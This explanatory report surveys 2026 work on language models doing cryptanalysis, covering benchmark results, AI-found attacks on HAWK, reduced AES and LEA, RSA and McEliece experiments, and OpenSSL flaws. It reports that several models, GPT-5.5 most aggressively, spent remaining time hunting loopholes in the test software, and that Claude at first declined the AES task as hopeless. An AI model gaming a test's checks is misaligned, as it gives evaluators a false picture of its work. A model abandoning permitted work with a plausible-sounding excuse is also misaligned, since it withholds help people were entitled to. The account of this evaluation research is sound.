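| Implementation bug | in code that contradicts a clear specification | Blender, COMET, Ding, EMBLEM, HiMQ-3, LAKE, LOCKER, pqNTRUSign, Ramstake, Twister |
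| Scaling artifact | in the reduction made for the test | none, since nothing was reduced |

The ten bugs are ordinary programming errors. Twister's code, for instance, confuses bits with words and skips parts of the message. The two underspecified schemes are harder to classify. LIMA's specification doesn't require programs to reject numbers written in a non-standard way, so a program can follow it exactly and still be insecure. All five models exploited this gap.

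The results for the weakened versions look different when sorted the same way. The table below shows the percentages as numbers of schemes, next to the number that the models broke by cryptanalysis.

| Model | Easy, all wins | Easy, by cryptanalysis | Hard, all wins | Hard, by cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 13 | 12 | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 21 | 10 | about 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 17 | 11 | about 1 |
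| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 16 | 12 | about 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50 | 38 | 24 | about 8 |

The four weaker models got nearly all their wins on the hard versions without cryptanalysis, for example by exploiting bugs in the code. A bug usually remains when the parameters change, which helps explain why these models' scores fall so little from the hard versions to full strength. On the hard versions, Mythos 5 did about twice as well as the others by total wins, and about eight times as well when only wins by cryptanalysis are counted.

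Each model also had eight or nine successes, mostly on easy versions, that relied on flaws introduced by scaling the schemes down. One reduced version of Twister left the last part of the message out of the calculation, so anyone could change that part without changing the hash. The original does not have this flaw. The genuine attacks mostly applied textbook methods to the smaller parameters, and Fluri and colleagues do not expect them to work on the full schemes.

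### SpoC and KINDI

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same key-recovery attack on SpoC, an authenticated-encryption scheme from NIST's lightweight competition. Because both models found it, luck is an unlikely explanation. The 128-bit version of SpoC treats empty messages differently and leaves out a protective step, which exposes enough of the internal state to reveal the key. The attack needs only two encryption queries and works on the complete scheme. Earlier public attacks worked on versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant. The flaw is in the mode, which is the rule for using the underlying permutation. The permutation itself remains unbroken.

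KINDI is a post-quantum scheme for exchanging keys. Many such schemes re-encrypt the decrypted message and check that the result matches the ciphertext received, which stops an attacker from learning about the key by sending altered ciphertexts. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time and published a proof that the scheme didn't need it. Mythos 5 found that a statement in the proof is false and built an attack that recovers the secret key from the scheme's responses to altered ciphertexts.

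The KINDI result fits a wider pattern. Earlier in 2026, Aumasson asked language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT, a leading cryptography conference, and the models found problems in most of them. An incorrect proof doesn't necessarily mean that a scheme is insecure, though KINDI was.

As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published either flaw before. Neither scheme became a standard, but the results show that a model can find a fatal design flaw in a publicly reviewed scheme in two hours without human help.

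### Remembering an attack or working it out

For the 49 schemes with known breaks, a model might remember the attack from its training data, which is harder to rule out than looking it up online. The models had internet access for installing software, but the rules forbade them to look up the algorithm or attacks on it, and the team found no such searches in the logs. The Claude models recognized FEAL-4, a cipher from the 1980s, and named the famous attack on it before reading much of the code. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 named neither the cipher nor the attack, and turned the cipher into equations for a general-purpose solver.

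The instructions also told models to work from first principles instead of recalling a solution. On one task, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks on the scheme were known but that it had to derive its own. A model under such an instruction may present a remembered attack as its own reasoning, so it's impossible to tell from the logs whether the model derived the attack or recalled it.

As a control, the team used AIMer, a winner of South Korea's post-quantum competition. Biryukov and colleagues published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, and all the tested models with disclosed training cutoffs have cutoffs in January 2026 or earlier. The attack applies to a form of misuse in which the same secret is combined with many public values. Each public value gives the attacker more equations, so having fewer values makes the task harder. The team tested the five models and the older Opus 4.7.

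| Public values available | Models that recovered the secret | Time for the best published attack |
|---|---|---|
| about 256 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | under a minute |
| 150 | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 | under a minute |
| 25 | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 | not given |
| 15 | none | about an hour |
| 11 | none | about 33 hours |

No model reproduced the paper's main method, which suggests that none had seen it. The successful models used simpler algebra. Two of them added a trick that isn't in the paper, which cut the requirement to about 24 values, compared with about 109 for the simpler of the paper's two methods. The models therefore worked out a good attack for themselves, but not the one experts regard as the real advance. The failures with 11 values are less informative, because even the published attack would have run far past the time limit.

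Success also depended heavily on chance. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 values but failed with 256, even though an attacker with 256 can ignore all but 25 of them, so its failure must have come from how that attempt went rather than a lack of ability. Success often depended on whether a model wrote its own compact program or handed the equations to a standard mathematics package, which ran out of memory or never finished.

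### Models that had the attack paper

In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues gave three models a paper or discussion post that explains the known attack. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, the scores should have risen to nearly 49.

| Model | Solved without the paper | Solved with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 44 |

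Opus 4.8 gained the most from the paper because it had often attacked the wrong target. In three tasks, it had tried for a harder goal when a simple forgery would have been enough, and the paper pointed it to the forgery. The other two models had mostly failed at writing and finishing the attack, and the paper helped less with that.

These gains may overstate how much the papers helped, because the models never opened the document in almost half of the tasks they solved in this setting. Sonnet 5 once took the paper for a leaked solution and avoided it. Reading the paper could also hurt performance. Sonnet 5 forged a signature for the scheme pqsigRM within seconds without the paper, but with it, the model attempted the published key recovery, which needs about 4,000 queries, and did not finish.

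### Why attempts failed, and what more time changed

In most failed attempts on schemes with known breaks, the model found the weakness and often named the attack, but ran out of time before it had a working script. A common mistake was to give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. On an 18-round version of Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly concluded that a differential or similar attack was the right approach, but went back to the solver each time. Sonnet 5 often had a correct analysis but hadn't completed the required files when its attempt ended.

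On full-strength schemes, however, most models concluded that the algorithm was secure and spent the remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 did so most aggressively, running hundreds of automated sessions for each idea. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and reported that it had failed. The instructions may have encouraged the search for loopholes by telling every model that the algorithm could be broken efficiently, although nobody has any evidence of that for full-strength AES.

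None of the five models broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE in the two hours allowed per task, though all three schemes have published attacks. These attacks need specialized mathematics and long programs. Fluri and colleagues then raised the limit to sixteen hours per task for Mythos 5.

| Time per task | Known breaks (of 49) | Easy (of 140) | Medium (of 140) | Hard (of 142) | Full strength (of 135) |
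|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 42 | 50 | 33 | 24 | 12 |
| 16 hours | 47 | 68 | 43 | 32 | 21 |

SIKE was broken after 8.9 hours and WalnutDSA after 3.5. On the schemes without known practical breaks, 57 failures became successes with the longer attempts and 12 successes became failures, which the team attributes to chance. In about 49 of the 57 gains, the two-hour attempt had already found the weakness. On the signature scheme MQDSS, the two-hour attempt produced an attack that would have taken 45 processor-hours, and the longer attempt found an almost instant one.

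The nine additional wins at full strength came mostly from implementation bugs, so more time did little for cryptanalysis of complete designs. But Mythos 5 pulled clearly ahead of the other models only when it had enough computation, whether the team measured the budget in time, money or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). A benchmark that stopped each attempt after a few minutes would have made the five models look more alike.

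Many of the remaining failures were near misses. In some, the model found a valid collision or recovered a key but did not deliver a working script. Fluri and colleagues think a little human help at that point could raise scores well above what the models achieve alone.

### Reactions and a newer result

Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the results early but worth watching. He also wrote that Anthropic had used the benchmark to find its attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES, but Anthropic describes the attacks as separate research projects. The benchmark could not have registered the AES attack, because it counts only attacks that finish on real hardware. Fluri and colleagues regard this restriction as a major limitation and suggest that models could instead prove theoretical attacks in a formal proof system. Anthropic plans to keep running the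 benchmark to track how models improve.

In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax published results for an unreleased model on the second tier, using the same setup. The model found collisions in the full versions of two hash functions from the SHA-3 competition, in 0.045 seconds for Waterfall and at most 2.3 seconds for Blender. It also recovered the shared secret of LOCKER, a post-quantum scheme, in two seconds at every parameter size.

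The models in the July study had broken Blender and LOCKER only through errors in the code. MiniMax's model also broke their designs, in LOCKER's case after the errors had been fixed. A scheme in which one test finds only a bug may therefore still have a flawed design. Language models have now exploited design flaws in at least five of the benchmark's full-strength schemes (Blender, LOCKER, Waterfall, SpoC and KINDI), compared with two in July.

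None of the five has been studied as closely as AES or SHA-3. Waterfall and Blender were out of the SHA-3 competition after its first round, and few people had reason to study them afterwards. Aumasson predicts that language models won't break the established symmetric ciphers, partly because experts have already spent thousands of hours attacking them. He also argues that most attacks on such ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored so thoroughly that a model is unlikely to find an entirely new class of attack. The benchmark results are consistent with this view, but they are much less reassuring about the many lesser-known algorithms that have never been studied so closely.

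## New attacks on cryptographic algorithms found with AI

CryptanalysisBench counts only attacks that a model can find and carry out within hours. Cryptanalysis research usually takes much longer, and much of it improves attacks that nobody will run. During 2026, researchers began to use language models for this kind of work too, on targets they chose themselves.

### HAWK

HAWK was one of the nine signature schemes in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), announced on May 14. Its signatures are only 555 bytes, and a device can produce them quickly with whole-number arithmetic. NIST cited this performance as a reason for selecting HAWK but encouraged further analysis of the fairly new mathematical problem behind it. No product used the scheme.

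That problem is to recognize when two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK starts from a very regular lattice and describes it in a way that hides its regularity. On graph paper, for example, combining the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) reaches every corner, but so does combining (8, 5) and (5, 3). The public key gives only the lengths of long steps like the second pair and the angles between them, while the secret key lets its holder recover the short ones. Anyone can find the short steps in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in several hundred.

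The attack uses a symmetry, a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself, like turning the graph paper by 90 degrees. Some of HAWK's symmetries are obvious and don't help an attacker. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a less obvious one would lead to the secret key, but they had not settled whether an attacker could do so. Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased Anthropic model, found a less obvious symmetry.

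In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) show that this symmetry appears as the shortest vector in a second lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key. Recovering the key therefore reduces to finding shortest vectors in a lattice of dimension n/2 + 1, or 257 for HAWK-512. The designers had based their security estimates on a lattice of dimension 2n, or 1,024. The reduction saves a great deal of work, because the work needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the dimension. The exponent falls by less than a factor of four, however, because the best earlier attacks already worked on smaller blocks of the large lattice.

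| Version | Cost before | Cost after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (small test version) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 10^32 |

The first row counts larger operations and the two lower rows count elementary logic gates, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The exponents in the table fall by 28 to 41 percent, somewhat less than the halving of effective key length that Anthropic describes. The estimating method in HAWK's own specification gives lower figures after the attack, near 2^81 for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024.

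Recovering a HAWK-512 key is still infeasible. Based on the gate-count estimate, a million machines, each performing a billion gate operations a second, would need about ten billion years. But HAWK no longer has the security level its designers promised. Doubling the key size would restore that level but sacrifice the efficiency that had made the scheme attractive. The attack doesn't transfer to Falcon, a related lattice scheme that NIST is standardizing.

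### How Anthropic found and checked the HAWK attack

One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, supervised the project. Several copies of the model worked together in an isolated environment with mathematical software and published papers. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access.

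Two copies of the model found the key idea together. The first began to investigate it but rejected it as infeasible, while the second found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack was sound. If the first copy had worked alone, the project might have recorded a null result on a scheme that the same model could break.

Anyone can check the attack by running the published code against a new HAWK-256 key. The security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer on NIST's public mailing list confirmed the result about five hours after its announcement on July 28.

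HAWK is no longer a candidate. Its submission team has withdrawn the scheme, according to a note on NIST's page *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, last updated on October 13. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, dates the withdrawal to July 29. News reports disagree on whether HAWK is still a candidate, probably in part because some documents still describe the earlier situation. NIST's page still lists HAWK among the nine candidates, above the note, and the abstract that Straznickas and Weis submitted on August 3 calls it "currently a third-round candidate".

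According to Qtonic Quantum, the withdrawal came about 17 hours after the public announcement. Anthropic had sent the attack to the designers in June, so they had more than those 17 hours to judge it.

### How close other researchers were

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent had worked towards an attack with Ludo Pulles, another designer, and believes in retrospect that only one modest step was missing. The model's attack uses their method for its last stage and an earlier method by Ducas for the second-to-last. Saarinen notes that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients.

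Ducas argues that the last step is often easier "because you know where you want to go", and that finding the right direction is harder. In support, Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. It does not say whether that person already knew an attack existed, which would have made the search much easier. The specialists also had the same ingredients but had not finished the attack, while the model finished it in 60 hours under a supervisor from outside the field.

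Human researchers also published a more ambitious attack on HAWK, but it failed. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that would recover the secret key in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. It appeared in June 2026, the same month Anthropic privately contacted HAWK's designers. A polynomial-time attack would have been much worse for HAWK than Anthropic's, which still takes exponential time.

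Saarinen tried to implement the algorithm with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. It repeats a random trial until one succeeds, so it runs in polynomial time only if the number of trials grows slowly with the dimension n. In very small tests, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded at n = 8 and none of 51 at n = 16. The result at n = 16 is weak evidence, because even at the n = 8 success rate, 51 trials would produce a success only about a third of the time. A more informative measure was the quantity that governs the number of trials, which rose about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330, when n doubled. At the growth rate claimed in the paper, it would have risen about eightfold. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published the analysis on July 5.

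Language models thus helped both to find a valid attack on HAWK and to refute an invalid one. Similarly, in August Saarinen asked a model to formalize a claimed quantum algorithm for a problem related to lattices, and the model pointed to two steps in the proof that looked wrong. Three other researchers then showed that the algorithm does not solve the problem.

### Seven rounds of AES-128

Anthropic published a second attack on the same day. It targets AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds, a version that already had several known attacks. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, describes the new attack as a modest improvement on work from 2013. It is faster than that work by a factor of 200 to 800, depending on how one measures the running time.

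The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by storing intermediate calculations in a huge table and looking them up later. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. It named the method a "Möbius Bridge". Computing the fingerprint takes longer than the old calculation, but the model found other savings that made up for most of the extra time.

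The attack still needs 2^89 operations and the encryptions of 2^105 plaintexts chosen by the attacker. A million machines, each performing a billion operations a second, would finish the computation in about 20,000 years. The data is the larger obstacle, because the owner of the key would have to perform 65,536 encryptions for every operation the attacker performs. At a billion encryptions a second each, the same machines would need more than a billion years to produce the data. The new method reduces the attacker's computation, which was already the smaller requirement, but not the amount of data needed.

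The seven-round attack that Fluri and colleagues list needs only 2^97 plaintexts, most likely because it is a different version of the same approach. A meet-in-the-middle attack can trade data, memory and time against one another. The version in the benchmark needs about 50 times fewer encryptions in total than Anthropic's, counting all encryptions regardless of who performs them, so Anthropic's speed-up does not make seven-round AES easier to break by every measure.

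None of this affects AES as people use it, because improving a seven-round attack by a factor of a few hundred doesn't make an attack on eight rounds feasible, let alone one on all ten.

### Persuading the model to try

How Claude found the AES attack may be more informative than the attack itself. One researcher built software that let Claude propose hypotheses and test them experimentally, then asked it to improve on the best cryptanalysis of AES. Claude at first refused to engage with the problem. It wrote that AES with five or six rounds was "just genuinely hard", and that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find.

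The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote its instructions to call for new ideas, and some of those ideas helped with six rounds. The researcher suggested moving to seven. Over the next three days Claude received only three more substantive prompts. It was told to stop looking for simple attacks, refused permission to switch ciphers, and finally encouraged to keep looking for something hard.

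The Möbius Bridge came at the end of those three days. Claude took a few more days to refine the attack into its published form, and produced about a billion tokens of output across the whole project. This project also cost roughly $100,000.

Humans chose the target, built the software and rejected the model's first answer, but their prompts contained no ideas about cryptography. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not improve on known attacks, and the model's explanation would have made this null result look well founded. Models learn from their training text that AES has a reputation for being unbreakable, so they may stop looking for attacks soonest on the most important ciphers.

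Verification took much longer than discovery. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the attack, and Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to judge it and write the paper. Unlike with HAWK, they could not just run the attack to check it. Green points out that nobody knows how much of the speed-up would remain once someone worked out every detail of a real implementation. A computer-checked proof could help, but an expert would still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

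Anthropic also released the model's reasoning from the session in which it found the key idea. In it, the model proposes and rejects several transformations before settling on this one. Outsiders could not repeat the search when the post appeared, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public.

### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic's post also contains preliminary results on two other block ciphers, LEA and Serpent. LEA is for small devices with little power and memory, and is included in an international standard. Serpent was a finalist in the competition that AES won.

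| Cipher | Rounds attacked / total | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | 13 / 24 | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 operations | under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 / 32 | more than 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | described as practical, no figures given |

The improvement on LEA is much larger than the one on AES. The previous attack was impossible to carry out in practice, while the new one takes less than an hour. It also reduces the data required by a factor of at least 2^68, to about 17 gigabytes of chosen plaintext in 16-byte blocks. LEA has had far less scrutiny than AES, so previous cryptanalysts probably left more room for improvement.

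Neither attack threatens the full cipher. The attack on LEA leaves 11 rounds uncovered, and the attack on Serpent leaves 26. A practical attack on 13 rounds still matters to LEA's designers, because it shows that earlier estimates of how much work an attack would take were a poor guide to the strength of those rounds. The obvious next step is to test whether the method extends to more rounds. Anthropic said in July that it was still studying how the attack behaves on 14 rounds, why some keys are harder to recover than others, and exactly how much data the attack needs.

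The LEA attack can be run to completion, so Anthropic could test it on randomly chosen keys and was much more confident in it than in the AES result. Outsiders could not run this test. In its July post, Anthropic links to full papers on HAWK, AES and CryptanalysisBench, and promises the LEA details after more investigation. Without code or a full description, readers have only the company's word for the LEA and Serpent results, so these deserve less weight than the HAWK result.

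The post mentions three further improvements, each less than tenfold, on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. Gains of this size are common in published work by human cryptanalysts and can depend on how operations are counted.

### RSA with 1024-bit keys

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two papers describing cheaper attacks on RSA with 1024-bit keys. NIST's guidelines have long barred keys this short for new signatures but still allow them for verifying old ones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

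Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two DeepMind agents repeated a computation that another group had used in September to forge a 1024-bit RSA signature. The agents worked on the same key. The other group forged the signature in a laboratory test with a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and signs data without revealing the keys.

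| | September experiment | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 1,380 core-years | 391 core-years |
| Elapsed time | five months | 3.2 days |
| Signing device | hardware security module | software simulation |

The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their errors without manual debugging. The amount of computation fell by a factor of 3.5, so most of the much larger saving in elapsed time must come from the number of machines. DeepMind used up to 300,000 processor cores. Antipov attributes the reduction in computation mainly to better code and organization, not to a new way of breaking RSA.

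The attack also requires unusual access to the signing device, which must answer about four billion requests containing data the attacker chose. At a thousand requests a second, this would take 46 days. The attack does not reveal the secret key, and it fails if the device computes the hash of each message itself. For the more common case of a short hash, the team estimated a 1,600-fold improvement in efficiency over the earlier algorithm, but it has not run the new method at realistic sizes.

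The second paper deals with factoring, which does reveal the key. Factoring a single 1024-bit key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years. DeepMind proposes doing part of the work once and reusing it for many keys. This shared work takes about as much computation as breaking one key, and each key after that takes about a thirtieth as much as before.

| Keys attacked | Cost one at a time | Cost with shared preparation |
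|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| 30 | 30 | about 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 34 |

The unit is the work needed to factor one key separately. An attacker who wants a single key saves nothing, and the saving approaches thirtyfold only for an attacker who wants hundreds. Nobody has implemented the method, and the estimate comes from a mathematical model. The attack applies to an obsolete key size, but it weakens the argument that old keys are safe because no single key is worth the effort of factoring.

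In September, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis, who had worked on the HAWK attack, also set a factoring record by using Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes it as the second record within 16 days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics cards running continuously. Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on these cards.

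In this case and in DeepMind's forgery experiment, the AI contributed engineering, which is easier to verify than new mathematics because anyone can check a factorization or a forged signature directly. Many theoretical attacks are never implemented, partly because few people have the time and skill to turn them into efficient software for thousands of machines. Agents that can do this in days will shorten the delay between a theoretical attack and a working one.

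### Challenge problems and an old letter

Saarinen used language models to attack the McEliece scheme, another type of public-key encryption. It hides a message behind an error-correcting code whose structure only the key's owner knows. In 2023 and 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered prizes for recovering keys from deliberately weak versions of the scheme. The hardest challenge solved before the deadline was TII-83.

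In August 2026, Saarinen reported solving five much higher ones with a method that emerged from experiments with AI. The method extends a key-recovery attack that a human researcher had recently published, and replaces a search with linear algebra.

| Challenge | Time | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII-129 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 80 GB | 28-processor server |
| TII-213 | 6 hours 45 minutes | 144 GB | 28-processor server |
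| TII-240 | 3 minutes 6 seconds | 2.7 GB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-246 | 3 minutes 11 seconds | 2.7 GB | 12-core laptop |
| TII-252 | 6 minutes 15 seconds | 2.7 GB | 12-core laptop |

Saarinen stresses that each label gives the cost of a crude brute-force search. The labels are not security levels, so the last row does not represent a fall from 2^252 operations to a few minutes on a laptop. The highest-numbered problems took the least time, so the labels predict real difficulty poorly. The attack works against particular parameters in these challenges and does not threaten Classic McEliece, the standardized version. The result is well supported, because Saarinen published the recovered keys and the official scripts accept them.

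An October result concerned a much older cipher, used in an 1809 letter from one of Napoleon's generals. TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered* reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read the letter, which gives the positions of French and allied troops and had been lying unread in an online archive. The article also covers tests of elliptic-curve encryption with Claude.

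Reading the letter was a discovery for historians and a clear advance on what models could do with simple ciphers in 2025, but it provides hardly any evidence about modern encryption. People applied ciphers of the letter's period by hand, and these ciphers left patterns of the language visible in the encrypted text, which modern ciphers aim to avoid.

### The missing failures

Companies and researchers publish the attacks that worked but rarely report how many other algorithms they tried, how long they spent on them or how often a promising idea failed. Anthropic presents the HAWK and AES attacks as the strongest it had found by July, but its post does not give the number of targets. The smaller gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 show that it tried at least some others with less success.

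The missing number affects the cost of an attack. Suppose a company runs ten projects at $100,000 each and one succeeds. The successful project cost $100,000, but the company spent $1 million to get a result, and could not have known in advance which project would succeed. Someone who wants to break one particular cipher faces even worse odds, because a success on a different cipher is no use to them.

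How Anthropic chose its targets also affects how far the results generalize. HAWK was new and had a lot of mathematical structure, and several earlier attacks had nearly succeeded. If Anthropic picked it for these reasons, the result is weaker evidence about other schemes than it would be if the company had drawn HAWK at random from a list. The attacks on SpoC and KINDI are more useful for judging this, because they came from a benchmark that also records which schemes the models failed to break.

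The record is fuller for mathematics, where Google DeepMind tested its research agent Aletheia on 700 open problems and published the overall outcome. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that most of the answers were wrong. Aletheia also disproved a decade-old conjecture and noticed an error that cryptography experts had missed. Someone who saw only those successes would think much more highly of the agent.

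Gaps in what companies publish are harder to interpret. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) notes that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the hundreds of mathematical papers OpenAI released in October. OpenAI may have left the subject out of its trials, failed to get results or held them back, and there is no way to tell which from the list. Companies sometimes publish results that favor the defenders. According to Martin, three of the four lattice papers Anthropic released in November support the security of lattice encryption.

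### Where cryptographers disagree

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Cong Ling of Imperial College London wrote to NIST's forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Ling had co-authored the HAWK attack that Saarinen refuted with the help of AI, and an earlier attack that reduced the dimension of the problem less than Mythos did. Ling saw a new era beginning and could imagine a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem humans have designed.

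Green's assessment is more moderate. He found the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, but he found the AES result much less interesting. He was concerned that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it, and Green thinks AI is especially good at this. On that view, many other schemes may be open to attacks that only require patiently combining published techniques.

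Green expects AI to threaten public-key schemes more than symmetric ciphers. Like Aumasson, he doubts that more hours of intelligent work will break symmetric ciphers. But he thinks too few people have studied the handful of problems behind public-key schemes to be certain that no better attacks exist. The 2026 results fit this view fairly well. The attack with the largest consequences was on a public-key scheme, whereas the one on AES reduced an infeasible computation by a factor of a few hundred. The LEA attack fits less well because it turned a theoretical attack on a symmetric cipher into a practical one, though only for about half of the rounds.

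Researchers also disagree about how much the models can do without people. Anthropic concludes that Claude can perform cryptographic research at the level of top experts. Saarinen considers current models really good, but finds that they can't reliably produce anything very advanced from a single prompt. In the process Saarinen describes, the researcher directs each step and has models from different companies check one another. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) takes a position between these, arguing that agents already devise new attack techniques but that a language model stalls on difficult cryptanalysis unless it has software designed for the purpose. Both of Anthropic's projects used such software.

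The same paper describes cryptanalysis as uniquely suited to AI because running an attack shows immediately and indisputably whether it works. This is true of the attacks on HAWK-256, LEA and the McEliece challenges, but the attack on seven-round AES requires too much computation to run, as do most published attacks on well-studied ciphers. Green reports from his own work that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. He expects the shortage of people able to check these results to slow progress for some time.

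Green still thinks the timing is fortunate. Much of the world is only now moving from RSA and elliptic curves to post-quantum schemes, so a flaw that AI finds today may rule out a candidate before products depend on it. HAWK had reached the third round of NIST's process, and its designers could withdraw it without anyone having to change a product. Ducas and his colleagues intend to keep working on the underlying problem, and they have more time to understand it now that they no longer have to meet a standardization schedule.

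## Flaws that AI found in cryptographic software and protocols

Flaws in cryptographic software affect people sooner than flaws in a candidate scheme such as HAWK, because servers, browsers and phones already run the software. Even if the algorithm is sound, a programming error or a single server reply that reveals too much can expose the data the algorithm protects.

### An old flaw in the use of RSA

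In the 1990s, a browser set up a secure connection by choosing a random secret, adding padding in a fixed format and encrypting the result with the server's RSA key. The server decrypted the message and checked the format. If the format was wrong, many servers sent back an error message.

Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 that a server's error replies were enough to recover the encrypted secret from a recorded connection. Anyone can alter an RSA ciphertext to multiply the number it encrypts by a known factor. An attacker could therefore send altered copies of the encrypted secret to the server, and each reply revealed whether the new number had the right format. Each correctly formatted number narrowed the range of possible secrets, and about a million replies were typically enough to find the right one.

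The attack did not make RSA itself easier to break. Programmers fixed the servers by having them continue with a random secret when the format was wrong, so that an outsider could not tell whether the format was right.

OpenSSL is one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries. *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, a public list kept by the project, includes a June 2026 variant of the flaw that Bleichenbacher's attack exploits. It affected functions that decrypt stored or emailed messages. OpenSSL already had a defense against the attack, but its programmers had switched it off in these functions. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported the flaw. The project rated it Low because it knew of no application that would give a remote attacker the replies needed for the attack.

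### Sixty flaws in OpenSSL

AISLE, a security company, reports that its AI system found three flaws in OpenSSL within eight days in August 2025. OpenSSL fixed them the next month. Five more releases, from January to September 2026, fixed 60 flaws. OpenSSL rates severity as Low, Moderate, High or Critical.

| Release | Flaws | Severity | Flaws linked to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low | 3 (AISLE) |
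| January 2026 | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | 12 (AISLE) |
| April 2026 | 7 | none High, at least 5 Low | 5 (AISLE, one shared with Anthropic) |
| June 2026 | 18 | 1 High, at least 5 Moderate | at least 10 (mostly Anthropic) |
| August 2026 | 9 | 3 Moderate, 6 Low | 2 (Trail of Bits with OpenAI) |
| September 2026 | 14 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 12 Low | not known |

The January figures come from the *OpenSSL Security Advisory* of January 27 (Mraz, 2026), and the August figures come from the advisory of August 25 (Mraz, 2026). *OpenSSLの脆弱性* (面, 2026) lists the flaws from September 2026.

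At least 29 of the 60 flaws fixed in 2026 are therefore linked to an AI company or its tools. This is only a rough measure of what AI found, because OpenSSL credits people and organizations but rarely names a tool, and other finders may have used AI without saying so. OpenSSL credits Gaynor, alone or with others, for seven of the June flaws without mentioning a model. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* (2026) takes these credits as a hint that Claude Mythos Preview was involved. The evidence is clearer for the high-severity flaw in the same release, which a researcher at the security company Calif found in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic.

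The advisories can also omit flaws. SC Media's *HollowByte vulnerability allows denial-of-service attacks on OpenSSL* (July 2026) described a flaw that let an 11-byte message tie up a server's memory. OpenSSL had fixed the flaw without announcing it.

In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort dates three of the January flaws to between 1998 and 2000. One flaw from September 2025 had been in the code for 15 years. The January flaw rated High was more serious but newer, affecting only version 3.0, released in 2021, and later versions.

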